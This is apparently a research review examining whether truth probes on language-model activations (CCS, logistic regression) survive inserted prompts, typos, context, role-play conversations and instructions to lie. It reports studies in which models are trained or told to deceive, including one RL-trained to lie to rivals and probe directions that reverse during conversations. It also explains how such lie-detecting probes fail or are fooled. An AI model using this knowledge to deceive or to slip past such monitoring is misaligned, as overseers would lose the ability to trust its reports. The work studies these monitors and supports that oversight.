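If a question's right answer is "Yes" and the prefix names "No", the "No" half of the contrast pair repeats a word from the prefix and the "Yes" half doesn't. Suppose a repeated word moves a text up by 1.5 along $w$ and a mismatch moves it down by 1.5. The true half then falls from +1 to −0.5, and the false half rises from −1 to +0.5. The same happens with the words swapped when the right answer is "No". Over a balanced test set, half of the "Yes" texts move up and half move down, so their average doesn't change and centring doesn't remove the shifts.

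This is the third row of the table. The result for DeBERTa, where naming the wrong answer took every method below 31%, looks like a noisy version of it. The result for UnifiedQA's CCS probe, which lost one point under the fixed request, looks like the second row after centring. Neither result requires the model to have a belief that the inserted text doesn't change.

This explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly, though. Putting the same fixed request after the question lowered the accuracy of every model's answers except T5's, and the probes generally lost accuracy where the answers did. The same words can produce a different shift for each question, because attention combines them with the question's own words. Nandi and colleagues don't report measuring whether a fixed request acts mainly through $c$ or through $r_i$.

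They also don't say which averages they subtracted from the altered activations. The released CCS code makes re-centring at least plausible. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of problems with that code, notes that the code normalises a dataset before splitting it into training and test parts. Anyone who ran altered questions through such code as a new dataset would have centred the altered activations on their own averages. Burns and colleagues also normalised each prompt format separately in their experiments.

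If Nandi and colleagues re-centred the activations, the one-point loss on UnifiedQA shows only that the shift remaining along $w$ was usually too small to reverse a pair, and the activations could otherwise have moved a long way. If they kept the clean averages, the result is stronger, because the "Yes" and "No" texts must also have shifted by nearly the same amount along $w$. Even then, a shift common to both halves of a pair would have cancelled, so the stable accuracy would not show that the activations stayed the same.

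The probe's sign is a smaller concern. The DeBERTa result implies that Nandi and colleagues did not choose the sign again on the altered questions. If they treated all models alike, UnifiedQA's 80% is not a 20% result turned into 80% by flipping the sign.

The remainder also depends on which part of the model is probed. If Nandi and colleagues probed the encoder of T5 and UnifiedQA, as Burns and colleagues did, a small remainder there doesn't imply a small one in the decoder, which produces the answer.

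### How much the contrast pairs do on their own

Most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, although it looks like a search for truth because its loss rewards a logical property of truth. When Burns and colleagues ignored the loss and classified by the top principal component of the differences between centred pairs, accuracy averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Using a direction along which the differences form two clusters gave 70.2%.

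Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, largely agree that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they found that principal components and simple clustering performed well and varied less between random starts than CCS did.

There is an algebraic reason for the similarity. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the two halves of a pair along some direction. After centring, both average zero, so

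$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which the confidence loss encourages. The last term adds to the total when the two halves have opposite signs, which the consistency loss encourages. A search for the direction of greatest variance therefore favours much the same probes, although its objective does not involve truth or probability.

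The simpler methods also kept most of their accuracy under the quiz with absurd answers. On UnifiedQA, the principal-component probe fell from 78.8% to 76.7% and the clump-finding probe rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell by 9.5 points. Any method that used centred contrast pairs could therefore get most of CCS's robustness to the quiz.

Untrained linear probes with random weights average about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, provided the experimenter picks the better of the two signs afterwards. Picking the sign contributes very little of this accuracy. If a probe's predictions are unrelated to the labels, choosing the better sign on 400 test questions raises its expected accuracy to only about 52%. The rest must come from the activations, where right and wrong answers apparently differ along a great many directions.

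If CCS is fitted on UnifiedQA or GPT-J and then refitted twenty times, each time excluding the directions already found, its accuracy hardly falls. Removing the first direction from UnifiedQA lowers accuracy across the datasets from 92% to 91%. The twenty directions may not be twenty different features, since many planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions. But the result does mean that a probe's robustness doesn't show it has found the one direction in which the model represents its beliefs. The fair comparison for a probe tested with inserted text is a random probe tested with the same text, which Nandi and colleagues included.

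Whether inserted text appears to harm a probe can depend on the probing method and the layer. A suffix that confirms the answer, or asks for a judgement of it, makes CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer but does not affect logistic regression there. The suffix harms CCS less eight layers earlier. The information is still linearly readable at the last layer, so CCS fails there because its unsupervised search does not find it.

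### A model that always answers YES

Common shifts also occur in answers, where they can make a model seem to know much less than it does. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed some premises and asked whether a candidate conclusion followed from them. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added or removed negation.

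The model answered YES all 1,200 times, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. A linear probe on the model's activations, tested only on proof structures it hadn't been trained on, had an AUROC of 0.964. This gap looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO. The margin was positive on every problem, so the model always answered YES, but it tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. It ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.887, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the cut-off between YES and NO was in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off alone raised accuracy to 81.0%. Placing it at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

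Most of the apparent gap between 50% and the probe was therefore present in the output all along. The part that required access to the activations was the difference between 0.887 and 0.964, and it shrank with size:

| Model | Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
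| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model had a different measurement problem. When it could write freely, its accuracy was 84.8%, below the 4B model's 93.2%, but 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO and were scored as wrong.

One of their tests inserted helpful text into the prompt. Adding four worked examples moved the 0.6B model's average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.9%. The AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. This is a direct measurement of a nearly pure common shift, and it shows that inserted text can greatly change a model's answers while its ranking of the problems stays about as good as before. Some problems did change places, as the rank correlation between the margins with and without the examples was 0.79.

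The pattern held across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the answers were at chance, regardless of how well the margin ranked the problems.

Villuri and colleagues also found that probe scores partly reflect things other than judging the logic. A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises deleted, because an invalid conclusion is often less plausible in itself. That shortcut mostly disappeared when the invalid conclusion reused the same words with the roles swapped. The probe without premises then fell to 0.592, while the one with premises still scored 0.915. In another test, the models wrote the conclusions themselves, and ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format,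 predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

Measurement differences don't explain the whole gap between probes and answers. On the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong, a probe trained on other structures gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time, a modest but real advantage. The models were small, the problems were artificial, and nobody was trying to mislead the model with false text. A study of inserted text should report the AUROC of the margin along with the accuracy of the answers. If the margin still ranks examples well, the text moved the threshold, whereas if the margin is near chance and the probe isn't, the probe has found information that the output lacks.

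### Uncertain answers and unequal training

A probe can also beat a model's answers because it does better on questions where both are unsure. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised linear probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and measured how confident the probes and the answers were when they disagreed. The study used no misleading text.

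They sorted the disagreements into three main kinds. In what they call confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer and the probe is unsure. In "deception", a word they put in quotation marks and don't mean as a claim about intentions, the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is confident in the right one. In heterogeneity, the probe and the model each do better on different subsets of the questions.

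Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions taken from web searches) and SciQ (science exam questions), the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely disagreed when both were confident. If the model represented the truth internally but gave a different answer, we would expect many cases where both were confident and only the probe was right.

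The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where confident contradictions were common. So were errors by the probe. The accuracies for GPT-J, in per cent, suggest a reason for caution:

| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On CREAK the answers were at chance. Liu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "true" and "false" to add up to 1, which doesn't remove a general preference for one of the words. GPT-J may, like Qwen3-0.6B, have had a usable ranking and a badly placed cut-off. That's a guess, since they don't report the ranking, but they think better prompts would probably change the pattern substantially, especially on CREAK.

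The combined column is a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 separate questions. On SciQ, this average scored nearly two points higher than the probe, so the model's answers contained correct information that the probe lacked. This is evidence against the idea that the probe captures everything the model knows.

The comparison is also unfair because the probe learns from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. The talk version of *Cognitive Dissonance* attributes the differences in calibration to this. Liu and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct answers. The fine-tuned model's answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the original model on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. CCS needs no labels for training, so this objection applies mainly to supervised probes.

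Uncertainty explains UnifiedQA's disagreements with CCS on clean questions rather well, since CCS was right in only about half of them. It can't explain the disagreements after a request for a wrong answer was inserted. These were far more common, and CCS was usually right. Most of the additional disagreements must come from questions that the probe got right and that the model also usually got right before the insertion.

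### Why a bad threshold cannot produce 27%

The miscalibrated model in the logic experiment scored 50%, while UnifiedQA scored 27%. This difference matters because a misplaced threshold can, at worst, make a model that ranks right answers well give the same answer to every question, which would still score 50% on balanced labels.

Nandi and colleagues say they calibrated the answers as Burns and colleagues did, so that half of all predictions are "Yes". Suppose this gives an accuracy of $a$ on a balanced dataset. A share $a$ of the questions whose right answer is "Yes" then lies above the threshold, and so does a share $1-a$ of those whose right answer is "No". Pick one question of each kind. With probability $a^2$ the "Yes" question is above the threshold and the "No" question below it, so the pair is certainly in the right order. With probability $(1-a)^2$ it is certainly in the wrong order.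 The remaining pairs lie on the same side of the threshold and could go either way. Hence

$$a^2 \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1-(1-a)^2.$$

For $a = 0.27$, the AUROC lies between 0.07 and 0.47, so UnifiedQA ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not, however the undetermined pairs are ordered. If the order within each half is neutral, the AUROC is 0.27.

Nandi and colleagues may have set the calibration on clean questions and not adjusted it for the altered ones, in which case the predictions needn't be balanced. That would hardly change the conclusion. At an accuracy of 27% on balanced labels, the share of "No" questions above the threshold is 46 percentage points higher than the share of "Yes" questions above it. Wherever the threshold lies, at least 46% of "Yes"/"No" pairs are then in the wrong order, so the AUROC is at most 0.54. The reported 27% is an average over datasets,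 but both upper limits also hold for the average AUROC. Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.887.

The request therefore reversed the order in which UnifiedQA ranked the answers, rather than just biasing it toward one label. A similar reversal occurred in the logic experiment without any request for errors. When Villuri and colleagues had models answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin of Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. Refitting the threshold brought accuracy only to about 50%, because no cut-off can correct a reversed ranking, though swapping the two answers would. They attribute the failure to the link between the verdict and the letters, and regard the verdict itself as intact.

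The measurement view therefore explains the behaviour of UnifiedQA's probe better than it explains the model's answers. Centring and pairing could account for much of the probe's stability under a fixed request. But a fixed request can reverse the ranking only if the model has some information about which answer is right, and the encoder probe can't show whether this was the same information that CCS found. A more direct test would be to read the decoder in the run that produces the wrong answer, with and without the request, and compare the remainder along the probe's direction with the change in the margin for each question.

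## The view that inserted text changes the representation itself

A third view is that inserted text changes the representation itself, so activations are much less stable than the first two explanations assume. In those explanations, the text either never reaches the model's judgement or moves the activations in ways that the scoring cancels. On the third view, a probe can fail because every activation after a prefix in a left-to-right model can depend on that prefix. The probe's direction separated true from false in the training inputs, but the way these models learn doesn't guarantee that it will still separate them when the wording or context changes. Clean probes should then normally fail under inserted text, and UnifiedQA's loss of only one point is the exception that needs explaining.

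### Moved or lost

When a probe trained on clean inputs fails on inputs with inserted text, the distinction between true and false may have moved to another direction or disappeared. Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 0), false ones have (−1, 0), and the probe's score is the first entry. If inserted text changes these activations to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the probe scores every statement 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. A probe retrained on the new activations would use the second entry and have an AUROC of 1. If the text instead gives both groups the same distribution of activations around (0, 0), the retrained probe's AUROC is also 0.5.

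A retrained probe's failure is therefore much stronger evidence that the representation has lost the information than the failure of a probe trained only on clean text. But this evidence covers only the layer, token and amount of training data tested. The same test applies to jailbreaks, where the probe is trained to detect harmfulness.

### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested probes on altered text to find out whether the information itself survives changes of wording. They fitted more than 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

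Their simplest dataset, True-False, contains plain statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three are MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), OpenBookQA (questions that take some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For these, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers to make a text that is either right or wrong.

They then added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or machine-translated the text into French or Spanish. These changes are meant to keep the meaning. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

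To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big).$$

Perplexity is higher for more surprising text, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. On OLMo, whose training data is public, perplexity correlated strongly with how often a text's word sequences occurred in that data.

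On the original True-False statements, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 by all three methods: a linear probe, a non-linear probe (a small neural network), and the model's own judgement. To get that judgement, Haller and colleagues showed the model six worked examples and then took the probabilities it gave for "true" and "false". They also fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity for each method, and in all three AUROC fell as perplexity rose.

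| Method | Slope as perplexity rises |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.43 |
| Non-linear probe | −0.46 |
| Model's own true/false probability | −0.64 |

These slopes are safer to read as a ranking than as amounts of lost AUROC. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor because it equals the correlation. For the non-linear probe on MMLU, they report −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another.

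The decline itself is more consistent. It appeared on all four datasets and in every model family, though Gemma 3 4B barely declined (−0.07) and Llama 3.1 70B declined most (−1.53). On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, AUROC started higher but fell about as steeply, so the decline wasn't limited to facts the model didn't know.

Typos, punctuation and Yoda word order lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC more, with no measurable rise in perplexity, so text that looks ordinary can evidently still change the representation. Part of that drop may come from machine translation errors that change whether a statement is true.

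Negation did not harm the non-linear probe's performance when the probe was retrained. Earlier researchers had found that similar probes, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues attribute that failure to the trained probe rather than the representation, so the distinction between true and false statements had moved in this case. Poulis and colleagues offer an explanation for linear probes. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, while the direction that works for both kinds of statement accounted for only about 10%. Training a probe on affirmative statements alone does not favor the direction that works for both.

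The model's own judgement declined faster than the probes' did, which supports the view that activations hold a better judgement than the output. A misplaced threshold can't explain the difference, because AUROC doesn't use one. But the probes were trained on labelled examples of the altered text, while the model had six examples in its prompt. The difference also may not hold for the largest model. As the Llama models grew, the model's own judgement became slightly more robust, while the non-linear probe declined much more sharply at 70B.

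### Adding context and leaving the statement alone

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied a case closer to inserted text, in which premises come before a statement. In one example, the statement answers a question about when New York has its shortest days, and the premises say that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. They trained probes without premises and tested them with premises.

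A logistic-regression probe on Llama2-7B assigned "true" an average probability of 0.50 without premises. The average rose to 0.78 when the premises supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it. When the prompt called supporting premises incorrect, the average was 0.59, so that label removed much of the increase but left it above 0.50.

A good truth probe should respond to relevant evidence, but this one responded about as much to irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences and divided the resulting change in probability by the change from the real premises. The ratio was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. These ratios ignore the direction of the change, so they don't measure how many answers became wrong. Probes trained with premises present did better, with ratios of 0.52 and 0.58.

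The model's output probabilities had ratios of 0.96 and 0.90, almost the same as those of the probe trained without premises. If the probe were measuring a judgement that irrelevant text does not change, it should have been more stable than the output.

The context also seems to affect the judgement through the same direction the probe reads. When Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's activations in Llama2-13B toward "false" along a truth direction, the probe's probability for statements the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points.

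Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the truth direction turns when context comes in. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one, once with context and once without. If the two resulting vectors are $v_c$ and $v_0$, a probe pointing along $v_0$ sees a separation of

$$\frac{v_0^\top v_c}{\lVert v_0\rVert} = \lVert v_c\rVert\cos\theta,$$

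where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If context makes the separation 10% longer but turns it by 60 degrees, the old probe sees 1.1 × 0.5 = 55% of that length. It gets the order wrong only if the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

In all four models (3 to 12 billion parameters), the vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the angle between them was smallest near layer 15 of 32. After the middle layers, the angle either levelled off or grew again. It was consistently larger for context that contradicted what the model had learned in training than for context that agreed with it. At Llama's last layer, contradicting context turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of irrelevant text did.

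A clean probe on a middle layer should therefore be more likely to stay accurate when false context is added than one on the last layer, where Nandi and colleagues placed theirs. But Adarsh and colleagues told the model which side to take before it wrote each completion, so their vectors may partly represent what the model was about to write. The angles also didn't consistently correlate with changes in the model's probabilities for "True" and "False".

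Clean probes still work in some new settings. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or" on Llama-3.1-8B, though less well with "or" on some topics. According to Adarsh and colleagues, that work also found that such probes generalize to questions answered from a supplied passage.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

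The most dramatic changes come from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model. They gave it yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and trained logistic regression on the activation at the answer token to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They then measured the margin,

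$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[s(q_i, a_i^+) - s(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $s$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the other one. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores non-factual answers higher. As in CCS, a shift common to both answers cancels, so a misplaced threshold can't produce a negative margin.

In their first test, they told the model it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. The instruction and the model's reply greatly weakened the separation. Adding two example questions with wrong answers then reversed it. A direction for ethical versus unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

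This probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one on questions both with and without the opposite-day text. The new probe had to find something that stayed the same under both. They tested it on two longer conversations, one in which the model discusses whether it is conscious and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

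| Questions | Preceding text | Model's accuracy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0% | Correct |
| General facts | Opposite day | 11.8% | Reversed for the first probe |
| General facts | Either conversation | 95.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Consciousness | None | 86.4% | Correct |
| Consciousness | Consciousness conversation | 36.4% | Reversed |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Correct |
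| Chakras | Chakras conversation | 0% | Reversed |

The conversations changed the readings only for questions on their own topic. In every row, the direction's readings tracked the model's answers, so the probe never indicated the correct answer while the model gave a wrong one. The correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute, which is one reason for including the chakras conversation.

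Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as the model playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. Replaying a script written by someone else had much the same effect as a conversation the model had taken part in. When the script had two copies of the model argue for and against being conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on unusual subjects caused much weaker changes when the conversation presented them as stories. After the chakras conversation, one extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the readings partway back.

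This evidence counts against a lasting change of belief, since few beliefs would switch with every change of speaker. But it doesn't show that the model keeps a separate, unchanged belief while playing a role, and the probe can't settle that because its own reading switched. The reversals also don't show a loss of information. If non-factual answers now reliably score higher than factual ones, the two groups can still be separated, though Lampinen and colleagues didn't retrain a probe within the conversations to measure how well.

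They also ran an experiment similar to the CCS robustness experiments on Gemma, a recent chat model. Of 100 CCS probes, they kept the 70 that classified general questions with at least 90% accuracy in an empty context. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on general questions, while Gemma still answered 95% of those questions correctly. This is the reverse of the UnifiedQA result, since here the model was more reliable than the probe.

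The reversals were clear in the 27B model, somewhat weaker in the 12B model and almost absent in the 4B model. In Haller and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B was also the least robust to changes of wording. These results give no reason to expect the problem to go away as models grow, though two sets of experiments aren't enough to establish that larger models are generally less robust.

### Instructions to lie

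Instructions to lie also change activations a lot, but it's less clear that they change the representation of truth. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On statements about cities, the instruction to deceive sharply changed Llama-3.1-8B's average features around layers 10 to 15, while the features under truthful and neutral instructions differed much less from each other. Long and colleagues still think the factual signal survives and later layers select the opposite word.

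Their feature measurements fit either view. They compare averages over a whole dataset, so the difference could be mostly a shift shared across examples that reflects only the instruction to lie.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four as well, but did poorly on lies that tell users what they want to hear. They also did poorly in a test where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements rather than true ones.

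*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) offers the best reply, showing that a truth probe can score below chance even when the truth is perfectly readable. In the experiment, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial.

A probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer when tested on rival trials. The true bit and the required answer are always the same on ally trials, so the probe could have learned either one. They are always opposite on rival trials, so a probe that had learned the required answer would score near 0 as a truth detector there, even if the model had not inverted its representation of the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

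This second probe also had about twice as many examples, some of them labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much separating the two labels helped. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may also be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. However, no model in this version lied reliably.

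Jayabahu also found that retraining can create an apparent failure. Fourteen variants of the system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B in different ways to lie to rivals. Probes retrained on the ally trials under each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single frozen probe, trained on ally trials under one reference prompt, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified ally trials perfectly.

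A retrained probe is therefore informative only if its training data includes cases where the truth and the required answer differ. Haller and colleagues' probes mostly avoid this problem because nobody asked the models to lie. In Jayabahu's experiment, the frozen probe succeeded, so most of the apparent reversals came from fitting new probes, not from the prompts' effect on the activations.

### How far typos can stand in for inserted text

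An obvious objection to using Haller and colleagues' results here is that nobody adds typos to make a model answer wrongly. They acknowledge that punctuation noise is unlikely in normal use and treat it as a tool for making text unfamiliar. (Typos are more relevant to probes that screen for malicious inputs, since an attacker can choose to misspell words.)

A more serious difference is that typos and translation alter the statement, while a prefix leaves it intact. A misspelt name can obscure which fact the statement is about, so the model may not form a judgement for a probe to detect. A prefix that requests a wrong answer doesn't obscure the question, and it's usually in plain English.

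Fading information and reversals also tend to produce different errors. Fading information moves a probe's accuracy toward chance, which could help explain why many of Nandi and colleagues' probes lost some accuracy but stayed above 50%. It doesn't explain why every method fell below 31% on DeBERTa. Reversals like those in Gemma 3 would explain that kind of result much better.

They also make the UnifiedQA result more puzzling. The opposite-day instruction is much like the request that Nandi and colleagues put before their questions. In Gemma 3, the instruction greatly weakened the separation even before any wrong examples appeared, while UnifiedQA's probe lost one point. Scoring is unlikely to explain the difference, since both experiments compare the two possible answers to the same question. The models' architectures might explain it. UnifiedQA has a separate decoder for writing the answer,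 while Gemma uses the same layers to read the question and write the answer, so an instruction about how to answer could more easily change what a probe finds in those layers.

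## Which feature does the probe follow?

UnifiedQA's probe stayed accurate when the prompt included a request for wrong answers, but that doesn't show which feature the probe followed. A probe that accepted the label "positive" whenever a film review contained many cheerful words would classify most reviews correctly. A request for the wrong answer wouldn't affect it, because the review would still contain the same words. The probe would therefore be robust without detecting any judgement about the answer.

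### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy CCS

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can perfectly satisfy the negation rule that CCS trains probes to follow. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to satisfy it.

Take any feature $h(q)$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its losses are

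$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

and its averaged answer is $\tfrac12\big(h + 1 - (1 - h)\big) = h$. The probe gets a perfect loss while answering every question by counting letters.

A companion theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Any trained probe can be made to match any feature by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ in both halves of each pair where the probe's answer and the feature differ. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, and so does the confidence loss, provided it is also low for outputs near 1, as in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use. The altered probe therefore has the same loss as the original.

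Both theorems allow the probe to output anything, but a linear probe can only follow a feature that has a suitable direction in the activations, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A direction that registers only the number of letters is unsuitable because it gives both halves of a pair the same score. The direction has to combine the feature with the label, scoring "Yes" high on even questions and "No" high on odd ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model represents such a combination strongly enough for CCS to find it.

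### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla, T5 and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used the IMDb and BoolQ datasets, along with DBpedia, which contains texts to sort by topic. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starts.

In the simplest experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On Chinchilla and IMDb, the unsupervised methods did well on the original prompts but got only 50% of the review labels right on the altered ones. The principal-component and clustering probes, and many of the CCS probes, had instead learned to identify the inserted word with 100% accuracy. Both prompts in a pair end in the same word, so the word alone can't distinguish them, and Chinchilla apparently represents a combination of the word and the label.

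A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated a randomly chosen opinion of hers about each review. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to classify the review. The same happened at the other layers tested. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were robust to a single statement of her opinion, but when the prompt repeated it several times, some CCS probes predicted her opinion instead.

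These probes may have detected whether the two mentions of "positive" or "negative" match, rather than Alice's opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by detecting the match, as may have happened with DeBERTa.

Another experiment added the same text to every question, as Nandi and colleagues did with their requests. The text contained worked examples in which Alice avoided the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then predicted her wrong choice for texts about companies but did well on other topics. The principal-component and clustering probes stayed accurate, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL.

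### Text present during training

In all of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained the probes on inputs that already contained the distracting text. Nandi and colleagues ran a different test, in which they trained on clean questions and added the text afterwards.

Suppose truth moves the difference between the two halves of a pair by ±1 along one direction, and Alice's opinion moves it by ±3 along another at right angles. A principal-component probe trained on this data picks Alice's direction because it has nine times the variance, and its accuracy on the reviews is 50%. A probe trained on data without Alice's opinions lies along the truth direction, so her opinion doesn't change its scores. If the two directions instead have a cosine of 0.2, her opinion moves this second probe's scores by ±0.6, which isn't enough to reverse an answer. With a cosine of 0.5, the shift is ±1.5,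 and the probe gives the wrong answer whenever Alice is wrong.

The experiments therefore show a risk in training unsupervised probes on data that contains inserted text, but they don't show that probes trained on clean data fail. The theorem applies to both kinds of probe. Nothing in the CCS loss favours truth over another feature that agrees with it on the clean questions.

The altered prompts may not have removed the right answer from the activations either. Logistic regression trained on the same prompts with correct labels performed well throughout. However, Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training data, and a linear classifier with $d$ weights and a threshold can generally fit any labels on up to $d+1$ examples. Their plots are better evidence, because the activations in the Alice experiment form two large groups by Alice's opinion, and each group divides by the sentiment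 of the review.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose errors have a known cause. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve datasets. The fine-tuning labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically wrong when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the Bob labels treat the true sum with its first digit raised by one as correct. For film and product reviews, they depend only on the presence of words from a list of 2,000 positive words.

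Mallen and colleagues trained probes in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. They express the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, which averaged 0.89. Recovering 89% of the gap therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and then classified Bob's hardest ones.

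| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression, single prompt | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means, single prompt | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

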